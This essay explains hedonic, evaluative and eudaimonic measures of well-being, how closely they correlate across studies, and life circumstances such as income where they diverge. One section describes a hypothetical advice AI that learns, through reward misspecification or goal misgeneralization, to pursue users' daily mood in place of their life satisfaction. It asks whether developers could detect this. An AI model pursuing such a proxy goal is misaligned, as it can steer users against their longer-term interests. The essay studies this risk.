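# When measures of human well-being diverge, and whether AI developers would notice an AI pursuing the wrong one

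## The three kinds of well-being measure and how an AI could pursue the wrong one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists, economists and government statisticians ask people questions and treat the answers as a measure of it. The three main kinds are hedonic measures of how people feel, evaluative measures of how they judge their lives, and eudaimonic measures of purpose, growth and competence. The same person can score high on one and low on another, which matters to anyone trying to raise well-being, including AI developers.

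Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, describes on the LSE Business Review blog a close friend who worked for a prestigious media company. She spent most of a dinner describing how miserable her boss, her colleagues and her commute made her, then said at the end, without irony, that of course she loved working at "MediaLand". If she had been surveyed, a diary of her moods at work would probably have scored low, and a question about her job satisfaction would have scored high. Dolan would go by the diary. She had always wanted to work there, her parents were proud and her friends slightly jealous, and he thinks she judged the job by its status and ignored her daily experience of it. Someone else might reply that it is her life, so her own judgment should decide. An adviser who wanted to help her would have to choose between the two measures, because her moods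 are a reason to leave and her satisfaction with the job is a reason to stay.

### Hedonic measures

A hedonic measure tracks how pleasant or unpleasant a person's experience is, either from moment to moment or over a recent day. The most direct method is experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment. As *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes it, researchers prompt people at random intervals during their daily lives to record what they are doing and how they feel. This leaves memory little chance to distort the answers, but the method is expensive and the interruptions are a burden.

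The day reconstruction method gets much of the same information in one sitting. Respondents go through the previous day episode by episode, write down what they were doing, where and with whom, and rate how they felt. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health lists twelve items for the method, four positive and eight negative. One asks respondents to rate how happy they felt during particular activities, from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, tested the method on 909 employed women and found that their reports closely matched established results from experience sampling. Day reconstruction covers the whole day, while experience sampling records only some moments, but respondents have to answer from memory.

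Large surveys usually use cruder measures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets standards for official statistics, publishes ready-made questions in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025). Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much of yesterday they felt happy, worried, calm, sad and so on. Statisticians subtract the average rating for negative feelings from the average for positive ones to get an "affect balance" between −10 and +10 ("affect" is the psychologists' word for feelings). Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD advises against these questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. For time diaries it has a simpler question, "Was this moment pleasant or unpleasant?", with answers from −3 to +3. Its shortest module has three questions and takes about a minute, and the only question about feelings is now about pain over the past seven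 days. An AI that relieved pain and an AI that made people cheerful would both be serving a hedonic measure, but they might behave quite differently.

### Evaluative measures

An evaluative measure is a person's overall judgement of their life. The OECD's standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). According to the notes for interviewers, the aim is to get a considered assessment, not the respondent's current emotional state. If a survey has room for only one well-being question, the OECD recommends this one. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries had collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A developer looking for a respectable definition of well-being would therefore probably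 come across this one first.

The Cantril ladder, which the Gallup polls use, measures a similar judgement. Respondents imagine a ladder whose top rung, 10, is the best possible life for them and whose bottom rung, 0, is the worst, and say which rung they are on. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, has five statements, such as that one's life is close to one's ideal. Respondents rate their agreement with each on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the five answers together give a more reliable score than a single question does.

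The word "happy" doesn't show which kind of well-being a question measures. The European Social Survey asks people how happy they are, "taking all things together". *SWB as a Measure of Individual Well-Being* (Clark, 2015) suggests that happiness with one's life is closer to an evaluation and happiness yesterday is closer to a feeling. The kind of well-being measured depends on what people are rating and the period they have in mind.

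Many psychologists count life satisfaction as part of hedonic well-being. *On Happiness and Human Potentials* (Ryan and Deci, 2001) describes the usual measure, "subjective well-being", as a combination of life satisfaction, the presence of positive mood and the absence of negative mood. *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being* (Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch, 2021) also treats all three as hedonic. This grouping is reasonable for comparisons with purpose and growth, but it could hide an AI's pursuit of the wrong goal. Dolan's friend, with her high satisfaction and low moods, would score somewhere in the middle, and an AI that raised one and lowered the other could leave the total unchanged. So "hedonic" here refers only to feelings, and life satisfaction counts as evaluative, as it does for the OECD.

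### Eudaimonic measures

Aristotle used *eudaimonia* to mean the highest human good, which he took to be activity of the soul in accord with virtue. Modern eudaimonic questionnaires are more limited in scope and measure purpose, growth, autonomy, competence or the sense that what one does is worthwhile.

The psychologist Carol Ryff drew one widely used set out of earlier theories of human development and mental health. It has six scales, each with statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

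| Scale | A statement from it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | "I tend to be influenced by people with strong opinions" (agreement lowers the score) |
| Environmental mastery | "I am quite good at managing the many responsibilities of my daily life" |
| Personal growth | "For me, life has been a continuous process of learning, changing, and growth" |
| Positive relations with others | "I have not experienced many warm and trusting relationships with others" (agreement lowers the score) |
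| Purpose in life | "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life" |
| Self-acceptance | "I'm pleased with how things have turned out" (about the story of one's life) |

Every scale mixes the two sorts of statement, so nobody gets a high score just by agreeing with everything.

Britain's Office for National Statistics uses a single question, which asks to what extent people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The OECD has adopted this question, with answers from 0 to 10, and warns translators that it is not about whether life is worth living. A longer OECD module adds statements about autonomy, accomplishment and self-esteem, and one about growth taken from Ryff.

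Eudaimonic well-being is the least settled of the three kinds. Martela and Ryan (2023), in *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, cite a count of at least 45 ways researchers have conceived of it. They see two main strands, one about meaning and purpose and one about how well a person functions psychologically. They would put three basic needs (autonomy, competence and good relationships) at the centre of the second. Abdallah and Mahoney (2024), in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-Being*, instead propose twelve elements, four of them as a core. A nurse who finds great purpose in the job but has no control over the hours could score high on a question about purpose and low on one about autonomy. Developers who said their AI would serve "eudaimonic well-being" would still have to choose which conception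 of it to use.

Some experimental evidence still supports separating this kind of well-being from feelings. Ryan and Deci describe a 1999 study by Nix and colleagues in which people who succeeded at an activity under pressure felt happy but did not gain vitality, while those who succeeded acting of their own accord gained both. Ryan and Deci place vitality, a sense of energy, nearer to eudaimonia.

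### What the measures stand for

These scores are only measures of well-being, and philosophers disagree about what well-being is. They usually sort theories of it into three families, each with a measure that suits it best. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though some count only what the person wants for their life as a whole, or would want if they were well informed. Life satisfaction questions best fit this family, or the closely related view that a person's own verdict determines how well their life is going. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people however they feel about them. Aristotle's view belongs in this family, and eudaimonic questionnaires come closest to it.

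Each measure only loosely matches the kind of well-being it is meant to capture. Ryff's scales rely on self-reports, so someone whose friends are all secretly using her may well report warm relationships that an objective list theorist would say she lacks. Life satisfaction scores depend on the standard by which people judge their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before his diagnosis, because he now looks at it with gratitude and fortitude, but who may still believe that he is worse off.

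Psychologists have disagreed about which measures of well-being to trust. Ryan and Deci recount an exchange from 1998 in which Ryff and Burton Singer called subjective well-being an often fallible indicator of healthy living. Diener and colleagues replied that Ryff and Singer were letting experts define well-being, whereas questions about satisfaction and mood let people tell researchers what makes their lives good. More data would not settle this dispute, because it is partly about who gets to define well-being. Developers who choose a measure for an AI to pursue are taking a position in the dispute, even if they don't intend to.

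Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) discuss these problems in relation to AI in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study from Google DeepMind and partner institutions. They point out that there is no tool for measuring pleasure, so researchers use a proxy, such as what people report about their pleasure, and expect it to rise and fall with pleasure itself. A proxy has high *construct validity* if it relates closely to the unobservable thing it represents. Researchers often have to weigh validity against convenience. Financial welfare is fairly easy to measure, but it often fails to translate into life satisfaction. Illness towards the end of life is a weaker proxy than it might seem, since a study they cite found that it accounted for only 20% of the variation in the well-being that people reported.

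Their point about causes matters more for an AI that acts on people's lives. Most existing metrics rely on things that merely correlate with well-being in past data, and the correlation may break once somebody intervenes. Suppose people who often phone their friends are more satisfied with their lives. An assistant that nagged all its users into a daily call would increase the number of calls, but it might not increase satisfaction. Researchers can rarely tell from old records alone whether phoning friends makes people contented or contented people like to phone their friends, which is why Gabriel and colleagues call for experiments.

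They take no position on whether assistants should try to raise well-being or only avoid harming it. But either aim requires a measure of well-being, which developers then have to build into the system.

### Two routes to the wrong measure

Developers do this largely by training the system on a reward. The system attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. For chat assistants, the score often comes from human opinion. Raters compare answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward. Development here means the whole period of training and testing before a model's public release. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation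 that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

The *target measure* is the measure of well-being that developers intend the AI to serve, and the *proxy measure* is the one it actually pursues instead. (Gabriel and colleagues use "proxy" more broadly, for any measurable stand-in for well-being.) If developers choose a target measure with poor construct validity and the AI serves it faithfully, they have made a mistake about well-being. They might also choose an excellent target measure but end up with an AI that pursues something else, which can happen in two ways.

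Developers might build an assistant that advises people about their working lives, intending it to raise life satisfaction. Users would have to live with the advice for months before their life satisfaction ratings meant much, so the developers might instead reward the AI for users' mood ratings at the end of each day. The AI would become good at improving users' evening moods. It might well tell Dolan's friend to resign, and she might well enjoy the following weeks and then regret for years that she had given up the job she was proud of. Researchers call this reward misspecification, because the training works as designed but the developers have rewarded the wrong thing. Gabriel and colleagues describe something similar in recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see next. These systems tend to optimize for short-term reward, partly to get positive signals from users'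 interactions. This need not conflict with users' longer-term well-being, but nothing ensures that the two agree, and commercial incentives can favour the short term.

An AI could also learn to pursue the wrong measure when its developers reward the right one. Suppose the developers pay for months of follow-up and reward life satisfaction itself, but in every training case the advice that most improved users' life satisfaction also most improved their mood. An AI that pursued mood would then have earned exactly as much reward as one that pursued life satisfaction, so which of the two the training produced would depend on something else, such as which was easier to learn. If the AI learned to pursue mood, this would usually be called goal misgeneralization, which means that an AI has learned to pursue something that went along with what its developers rewarded. After release, it would go on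 improving people's moods, and everyone would be satisfied with it until it met someone like Dolan's friend, for whom the best advice for mood and the best advice for life satisfaction differ.

In practice the two can combine. If the reward comes from a model of human preferences, that model may have learned to reward something that merely accompanied what the raters valued. The assistant then learns from a faulty reward that nobody wrote down. Gabriel and colleagues list such errors, which they call "reward misidentification" and "causal confusion", among the reasons people might mistake manipulative behaviour for help.

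How an AI came to pursue the wrong measure affects how its developers could find the error. If they want life satisfaction but reward mood, they could in principle find it by comparing the reward with what they meant to reward. Further training on that reward will not help, because the AI earns more as it gets better at improving mood. If they reward life satisfaction and the AI learns to pursue mood anyway, the reward contains no mistake. But the AI would then earn less whenever mood and life satisfaction favour different advice, so the developers could catch the error, and perhaps train it away, provided that such cases arise before release and somebody measures their outcomes.

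If an AI pursues a different measure of well-being from the one its developers intended, could the developers detect this during development? Or would the difference show only once the AI optimized strongly, searching so hard for high scores on its own measure that the two measures diverged?

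## How closely the measures agree across people

Psychologists agree that people who enjoy their days also tend to be satisfied with their lives and to feel that what they do is worthwhile. They disagree about whether hedonic, evaluative and eudaimonic measures are so closely correlated that they all measure the same thing. If they do, developers who surveyed their users would find hardly anyone like Dolan's friend, who has low moods but high job satisfaction. Otherwise, even an ordinary survey would include many people who score high on one measure and low on another.

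Researchers usually measure agreement with the correlation, *r*. When *r* is 1, a person's score on one measure predicts their score on the other exactly, and when *r* is 0, it does not help predict the other. A negative *r* means one score tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) in one measure that the other accounts for.

Fancourt and Steptoe (2018), in *Community group membership and multidimensional subjective well-being in older age*, calculated these correlations for 2,548 people aged 55 and over in a long-running English survey. They measured pleasure, life satisfaction and two eudaimonic qualities, with these results:

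| | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Control and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.55 | | |
| Control and autonomy | 0.51 | 0.50 | |
| Self-realisation | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Fancourt and Steptoe measured negative feelings with a short depression questionnaire, and the scores had correlations between −0.38 and −0.44 with the other four measures. Each of the five measures accounted for only 15% to 45% of the variance in any other, so they analysed the measures separately. But the correlations don't divide neatly by type of well-being, since self-realisation correlates more strongly with pleasure and with life satisfaction than with the other eudaimonic measure, control and autonomy.

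With a correlation of 0.55, about 31% of people will be above average on one measure and below average on the other, if scores on both follow a bell curve.

### The case for one thing

In 2008 Kashdan, Biswas-Diener and King questioned whether hedonic and eudaimonic well-being were worth separating, because the measures correlate strongly and researchers had defined eudaimonic well-being loosely. Disabato and colleagues (2016) later surveyed 7,617 people around the world. Maddux reports in *Are There Different Types of Subjective Well-Being?* that they found a correlation of 0.96 between the most widely used hedonic and eudaimonic measures. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) reports that the correlation was above 0.90 in each of seven world regions. It also cites a study of 41,461 people that found a correlation of 0.97 between positive feelings and positive functioning.

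These are *latent* correlations, which are usually higher than raw ones like those in the English table. Researchers estimate them with factor analysis, which infers a few unobserved factors from the correlations among many measures. For example, they might assume that life satisfaction, frequent good moods and infrequent bad moods all reflect one factor and that Ryff's six scales all reflect another, then estimate how closely the two factors correlate. Most of these studies count life satisfaction as hedonic, so they test whether eudaimonic well-being differs from the other two kinds combined.

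Goodman and colleagues compared two popular models of well-being among 517 American adults recruited online. One was subjective well-being, measured with questions about life satisfaction, happiness and negative emotions. The other was PERMA, a model by the psychologist Martin Seligman that consists of positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The latent correlation between the two was 0.98. This might have been because both models included cheerful feelings, but the correlation was still 0.95 after they took out happiness and positive emotions.

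They then compared how the two factors correlated with 24 strengths of character, such as gratitude and curiosity. The two correlations with a given strength differed by 0.02 on average and never by more than 0.07. They also looked for groups of people with distinctive patterns of scores, and found a low group (29%), a medium group (52%) and a high group (20%). Each group was low, medium or high on everything, so none was high on one model and low on the other. This suggests that individuals like Dolan's friend don't form a large and recognisable type, though they might be scattered through all three groups.

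### The case for several

Ryff argued in 1989 that questions about mood and satisfaction leave out much of what it means to function well. Ryan and Deci take a similar view, and *Clarifying the Concept of Well-Being* (Martela and Sheldon, 2019) builds on their theory of basic psychological needs, such as autonomy and competence. On this account, meeting those needs makes people feel better and more satisfied with their lives. Causes correlate with their effects, so we should expect a high correlation even if the measures capture different things. Maddux, who favours the view that they capture the same thing, concedes that researchers don't know what causes what here.

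In *Optimizing Well-Being*, Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff (2002) analyzed answers from 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74. As they predicted, two correlated factors, one for subjective well-being and one for Ryff's six scales, fit the answers better than a single factor did. People who scored higher on Ryff's scales than on subjective well-being tended to be younger, better educated and more open to new experiences than people with the opposite pattern. Both sides cite the study. Keyes and colleagues called the two kinds of well-being related but distinct, while Goodman and colleagues list the paper among those whose latent correlations, from 0.76 to 0.97, suggest that there is little difference between them.

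*The full life revisited* (Mise and Busseri, 2020), a smaller study of 325 Canadian students, found that a one-factor model fitted badly and a two-factor model fitted almost perfectly. Students' combined hedonic scores correlated at 0.54 with their combined eudaimonic scores. The one-factor model failed because the two eudaimonic questionnaires correlated more strongly with each other than a single factor could explain. Two questionnaires on similar themes might well do that whatever the structure of well-being, so the result is weaker support for two kinds of well-being than the model fits suggest.

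Some researchers have found much lower latent correlations. Goodman and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Compton, who found 0.08 to 0.42 among subjective well-being, personal growth and religiosity, and work by the psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo, who found 0.36 to 0.60 among subjective, psychological and social well-being. In later Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples, none exceeded 0.71. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* (2019), by Joshanloo and the philosopher Dan Weijers, maps the measures without using factors, placing highly correlated ones close together. It uses data from 3,988 Americans, 634 Japanese and 525 Iranian students. In all three countries, feelings and life satisfaction fell on the opposite side of the map from Ryff's six scales. From top to bottom, life satisfaction lay near purpose, growth and good relationships, while freedom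 from negative feelings lay at the other end, near autonomy.

The studies above all count life satisfaction as hedonic, at least initially, but Kapteyn and colleagues did not. They surveyed 4,339 members of an American internet panel, and 4,031 of them again a few weeks later, using several standard evaluative questions and lists of feelings from the previous day. The questions about people's present lives, from the Satisfaction with Life Scale to the Cantril ladder, all fell on one factor. Positive and negative feelings fell on two separate factors, which distinguish a calm day without much joy from a joyful day full of worry. When the list of feelings included tiredness, boredom and pain, these formed a further factor.

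The one eudaimonic question, on whether the things people do are worthwhile, joined the evaluative factor. This may be due more to the survey's design than to the nature of purpose, since a single question can hardly form a factor by itself. But official statisticians use this question to represent eudaimonic well-being, and its answers follow much the same patterns as answers about life satisfaction. Kapteyn and colleagues also used a version of factor analysis that requires the factors to be uncorrelated, so it can show which questions belong together but not how closely feelings and evaluations agree.

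### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.98 comes from unreliable answers. People misread questions, hesitate between a 6 and a 7, or answer differently on another day. This noise lowers the correlation between two measures even if they measure the same thing.

Researchers can estimate a measure's reliability by asking the same people twice and correlating the answers. Kapteyn and colleagues did this at an average interval of 27 days and got correlations of 0.79 for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, 0.67 and 0.74 for two single questions about life satisfaction, and 0.65 for the "worthwhile" question. Earlier researchers had estimated about 0.60 for single questions. Kapteyn and colleagues got lower correlations for yesterday's happiness (0.57) and yesterday's anxiety (0.45), partly because people's days really do differ.

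Psychologists use these figures to estimate what the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

The formula assumes that each score is a true score plus random error, and that the errors on the two measures are unrelated. The errors then increase the variance of each measure without changing how the two vary together, which weakens the correlation. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true scores, so error in that measure multiplies the correlation by the square root of its reliability.

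Suppose the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with a reliability of 0.8, has an observed correlation of 0.50 with a single question whose reliability is 0.6. The product of the reliabilities is 0.48 and its square root is about 0.69, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.50 ÷ 0.69, or 0.72. This correction raises the shared variance from 25% to 52%. Even if the two measured exactly the same thing, their observed correlation would be only about 0.69.

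*Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being* (Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2021) applied this correction for unreliable answers to three online samples of 504, 303 and 406 people. After the correction, hedonic well-being correlated 0.79 with life satisfaction and 0.62 with eudaimonia, and life satisfaction correlated 0.72 with eudaimonia. These correlations are high, but unreliable answers clearly don't explain all of the disagreement between the measures.

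Measurement error doesn't explain the gap between the raw and latent correlations in the data of Goodman and colleagues either. Among their 517 participants, the raw correlation between life satisfaction and meaning was 0.69, and correcting it with the reliabilities they report gives about 0.75. For life satisfaction and engagement, the correction raises the correlation from 0.38 to only 0.52. Yet the latent correlation between the two models in the same sample was 0.98.

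The difference arises because a latent factor leaves out more than error. The factor for subjective well-being contains only what satisfaction, happiness and freedom from negative emotions have in common. Anything specific to life satisfaction drops out along with the error, even if it is real, such as the pride that Dolan's friend took in her employer. So a latent correlation of 0.98 means that the common cores of two sets of measures closely match, not that any measure in one set could stand in for any measure in the other. Goodman and colleagues accept this. They conclude that well-being is one factor with distinct facets, and say their results don't make positive feelings and meaning redundant.

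The correlation also depends on the choice of factor model. In the standard "confirmatory" kind, researchers assign each measure to only one factor. If a scale for purpose in life also picks up good moods directly, the model can account for that only by raising the correlation between the two factors. Joshanloo prefers an exploratory method that lets every measure depend on every factor, which lowers the correlation. When Goodman and colleagues tried his method on their own data, it fell from 0.98 to 0.85, and the two factors no longer matched the two models of well-being. Relationships, for instance, now grouped with satisfaction and happiness. They were wary of the result because one estimate took a value that often means a researcher has asked for more factors than the data contain. Dropping the happiness question removed that problem and left the correlation at 0.86. They recommend using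 both methods, which seems right, since the correlation depends on the model's assumptions either way.

Other influences push correlations up. People who are in a good mood when they take a survey, or who tend to pick the high end of any scale, will give more positive answers to every question. Goodman and colleagues had people answer every well-being question in a single online session, on the same five-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". They acknowledge that some may have rushed. Question order can also matter. In one analysis by Kapteyn and colleagues, a question about how happy people felt yesterday loaded on the evaluative factor. They suspect that some people were still rating their lives, because the question came straight after one about life satisfaction.

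Correcting for unreliability makes this problem worse, because the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. In the worked example, error makes up 20% of the variance of one measure and 40% of the other. If a passing mood made those errors correlate at 0.5, it would account for about 0.14 of the observed correlation of 0.50. The true correlation would then be about 0.52, far below the 0.72 that the formula gives.

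Margolis and colleagues measured one such influence, people's tendency to describe themselves in flattering terms. This tendency had corrected correlations of 0.49 with hedonic well-being, 0.42 with life satisfaction and 0.48 with eudaimonia. Holding it constant would lower hedonic well-being's correlation with eudaimonia from 0.62 to about 0.50, and its correlation with life satisfaction from 0.79 to about 0.74. This adjustment is probably too large, because one item used to measure the tendency is "I am very confident of my judgments", and people whose lives are going well may sincerely agree with that.

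Some evidence that the scales measure one thing doesn't depend on questionnaires alone. Margolis and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Nave, Sherman and Funder, who compared a happiness scale with Ryff's scales. Both had much the same correlations with people's reputations among those who knew them, clinicians' judgements of their personality, and their social behaviour. A shared style of answering the questionnaires couldn't easily produce these similar correlations.

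### Which eudaimonic measure

How closely the measures agree also depends on what researchers count as eudaimonic. Martela and Sheldon counted at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic well-being, which drew on 63 different constructs, from mindfulness to volunteering. They cite a review of five common questionnaires that found no element shared by all five. They also report that correlations between hedonic and eudaimonic states (how people are at a given time) have ranged from −0.3 to 0.8, depending on the measures.

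Even among well-established scales the range is wide:

| Eudaimonic measure | Correlation with feelings | Correlation with life satisfaction | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (Ryff) | 0.30 | 0.23 | Joshanloo and Weijers, US sample |
| Purpose in life (Ryff) | 0.44 | 0.44 | Joshanloo and Weijers, US sample |
| Self-acceptance (Ryff) | 0.60 | 0.56 | Joshanloo and Weijers, US sample |
| Engagement (PERMA) | 0.52 | 0.38 | Goodman and colleagues |
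| Meaning (PERMA) | 0.78 | 0.69 | Goodman and colleagues |
| Riverside Eudaimonia Scale, corrected | 0.62 | 0.72 | Margolis and colleagues |
| Ryff's six scales combined, corrected | 0.76 | 0.85 | Margolis and colleagues |

The last two rows come from the same research project, so the gap between them comes from differences in the questions. Margolis and colleagues wrote the Riverside scale to match what philosophers mean by eudaimonia, with items on topics such as fulfilling one's creative or intellectual potential. They point out that some of Ryff's items come close to asking about life satisfaction or mood. For example, people who say they are pleased with how the story of their life has turned out are more or less saying that they are satisfied with it. Ryff's scales therefore agree with life satisfaction partly because some of the items ask nearly the same question.

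Evaluative measures vary too, though less. Joshanloo and Weijers had scores on two life satisfaction scales for the same Japanese respondents. Freedom from negative feelings had a correlation of 0.46 with the scale that asked about life overall and particular areas of it, such as work and health, and 0.33 with the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

### One core and several remainders

Both sides could be right, because measures can share a general factor and still differ. Margolis and colleagues also included desire fulfilment and a scale for wealth, looks, sex and status. They found that one factor was enough to summarise all five types of well-being, but warned that findings about one type may not carry over to another. *The ABC of happiness* (Al Nima, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used a model in which every question reflects both a general factor and a narrower one. In its sample of 435 people,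 the general factor explained 64% of the variance shared by questions about feelings, life satisfaction and harmony in life. Most of the questions about positive feelings and life satisfaction reflected the general factor more than their narrower one, while the questions about negative feelings reflected their narrower factor more.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the remaining part. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, an April 2025 draft essay from Replication Index, argues that researchers who average all the measures together treat the distinctive part of life satisfaction as error, when it may show what people themselves care about. In the essay's example, one person has middling positive feelings, equally strong negative ones and a life satisfaction score of 9, while another has much better feelings but a score of 6. Which of them is better off depends on the measure.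 The essay also reanalyses data from about 30,000 people. The data are consistent with people judging their lives partly by how they have felt, but they fit equally well with an underlying sense of well-being influencing both feelings and life satisfaction.

The part of a measure that no other measure shares matters more for an AI than for most psychologists, because an AI that pursues the measure pursues that part too. A researcher who wants to know who is generally doing well can rely on what the measures have in common.

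The corrected correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 from Margolis and colleagues are probably the fairest guide, because they compare one measure with another and allow for noise, though shared answering style may still inflate them. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means about 21% of people are above average on one measure and below average on the other, and a correlation of 0.62 means about 29% are. Many of these people will be close to average on both, so the disagreement will often be slight. Even at the 0.96 that Disabato and colleagues found, the share would be about 9%, or some 90,000 people in a service with a million users. These figures describe only how people differ from one another, which need not match how one person's scores change when they are given advice.

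## Life circumstances in which the measures disagree

People whose scores on different measures of well-being disagree often share a circumstance, such as children at home, a high income or no job. Researchers have looked for these patterns in surveys and diaries with anywhere from a few hundred to several hundred thousand participants. Most of these studies compare different people at one point in time, so a gap between the measures may come from the circumstance itself or from the sort of people who end up in it.

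### Income

Income is the best-known circumstance in which the measures disagree. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup telephone survey of Americans. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes or no to whether they had felt enjoyment, sadness, stress and other emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". Each doubling of income went with roughly the same rise in ladder scores. Feelings also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year.

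People with household incomes over $120,000 a year placed themselves 0.23 rungs higher on the ladder than people with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000. Their score for positive feelings was only a third of a percentage point higher, which could be chance even with about 113,000 people in the comparison. The measures agreed for poor respondents, who had low ladder scores and bad days. Troubles such as headaches also seemed to hurt them more. Among people with under $1,000 a month, the average rate of sadness and worry was 70% for those with a headache and 38% for those without. Among people with at least $3,000 a month, the rates were 38% and 19%.

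*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?", on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feelings improved with log income just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions in earlier studies had produced the plateau. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of answers from even the poorest group were at the top of the scale for positive feelings, so richer people had little room to score higher. His participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the census.

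Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) ranked the people in each income band from least to most happy and compared those at the same rank across bands. At the 15th percentile, happiness rose with log income up to $100,000 (a slope of 1.9) and then almost stopped rising (0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero). At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed above $100,000, and at the 85th it became steeper. Happiness therefore plateaued only for the least happy 15% to 20%. The three researchers suggest that the miseries that remain at that income may be ones money doesn't relieve, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression.

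The plateau seemed to apply to everyone because of the survey's response scale. In the richer groups of the Gallup survey, the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could hardly distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a test of mental functioning that nearly all healthy people pass, which can measure dementia but not differences in normal ability. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore drawn a conclusion about happiness from what was in effect a measure of unhappiness.

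When Killingsworth measured life satisfaction and momentary feelings on similar continuous scales, the gap was smaller, but log income still correlated more strongly with satisfaction (0.17) than with feelings (0.09). Noise probably doesn't explain the difference, since the score for feelings averaged about 50 reports per person, while the score for satisfaction came from a single question. Both correlations are weak, with income accounting for about 3% of the variance in satisfaction and 1% in feelings. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

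The link between income and feelings looks weaker still in time diaries. Kudrna and Kushlev (2022), in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, reanalysed diaries from 33,976 Americans and 6,766 Germans and found no overall relationship between household income and happiness during the day. When they split the Americans into 16 income groups, people on $35,000 to $40,000 were 0.16 points happier, on a scale from 0 to 6, than people on $150,000 or more. But 16 groups allow 120 comparisons, and a few would probably show a difference this large by chance.

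British diaries even suggest that the two measures move in opposite directions as income rises. Hoang and Knabe (2020), in *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, used a nationally representative survey from 2014 and 2015 in which people rated how much they enjoyed every activity on two separate days. With employment, age, education and family held constant, people with twice the household income reported life satisfaction about 0.2 points higher (on a 0 to 10 scale) and daily enjoyment about 0.1 points lower (on a 1 to 7 scale). Hoang and Knabe think long working hours might explain the lower enjoyment. The negative link between income and enjoyment is fragile. It nearly vanished when they used income in pounds instead of its logarithm, then returned when they also left out the richest and poorest 5%.

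In *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being*, Schöllgen, Kersten and Rose (2019) linked a survey of 3,364 German employees to 13 years of official income records. Income had stronger and more consistent links with life satisfaction than with the balance of good and bad feelings over the past four weeks. Because the incomes came from official records, any misreporting by respondents can't fully explain this difference. In all of these studies, richer people are more satisfied with their lives, but their feelings range from slightly better to slightly worse.

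### Headaches, weekends and degrees

The Gallup data also cover circumstances that people don't usually think of as tests of a well-being measure. Kahneman and Deaton estimated the difference that each one made with the others held constant, and expressed it as a multiple of the difference for having at least $4,000 a month. Converting the multiples back gives approximate figures:

| Circumstance | Ladder (rungs) | Positive feelings (percentage points) | Stress (percentage points) |
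|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $4,000 a month | +0.64 | +3 | −3 |
| College degree | +0.31 | 0 | +6 |
| Aged 60 or over | +0.32 | +2 | −19 |
| Children at home | −0.07 | 0 | +7 |
| Weekend | 0.00 | +3 | −14 |
| Headache yesterday | −0.50 | −13 | +29 |
| No social contact yesterday | −0.48 | −21 | +11 |

Because Kahneman and Deaton rounded the income differences, the figures for feelings could be off by about a sixth.

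The ladder and positive feelings rarely disagree here about whether a circumstance is good or bad, but they weight the circumstances very differently, so they can disagree about a choice that trades one for another. On the ladder, having the higher income matters somewhat more than being free of headaches, while for positive feelings, being free of headaches matters more than four times as much as the income. If somebody could take a better-paid job that gave them headaches, an AI that pursued ladder scores might recommend the job, and an AI that pursued positive feelings might advise against it.

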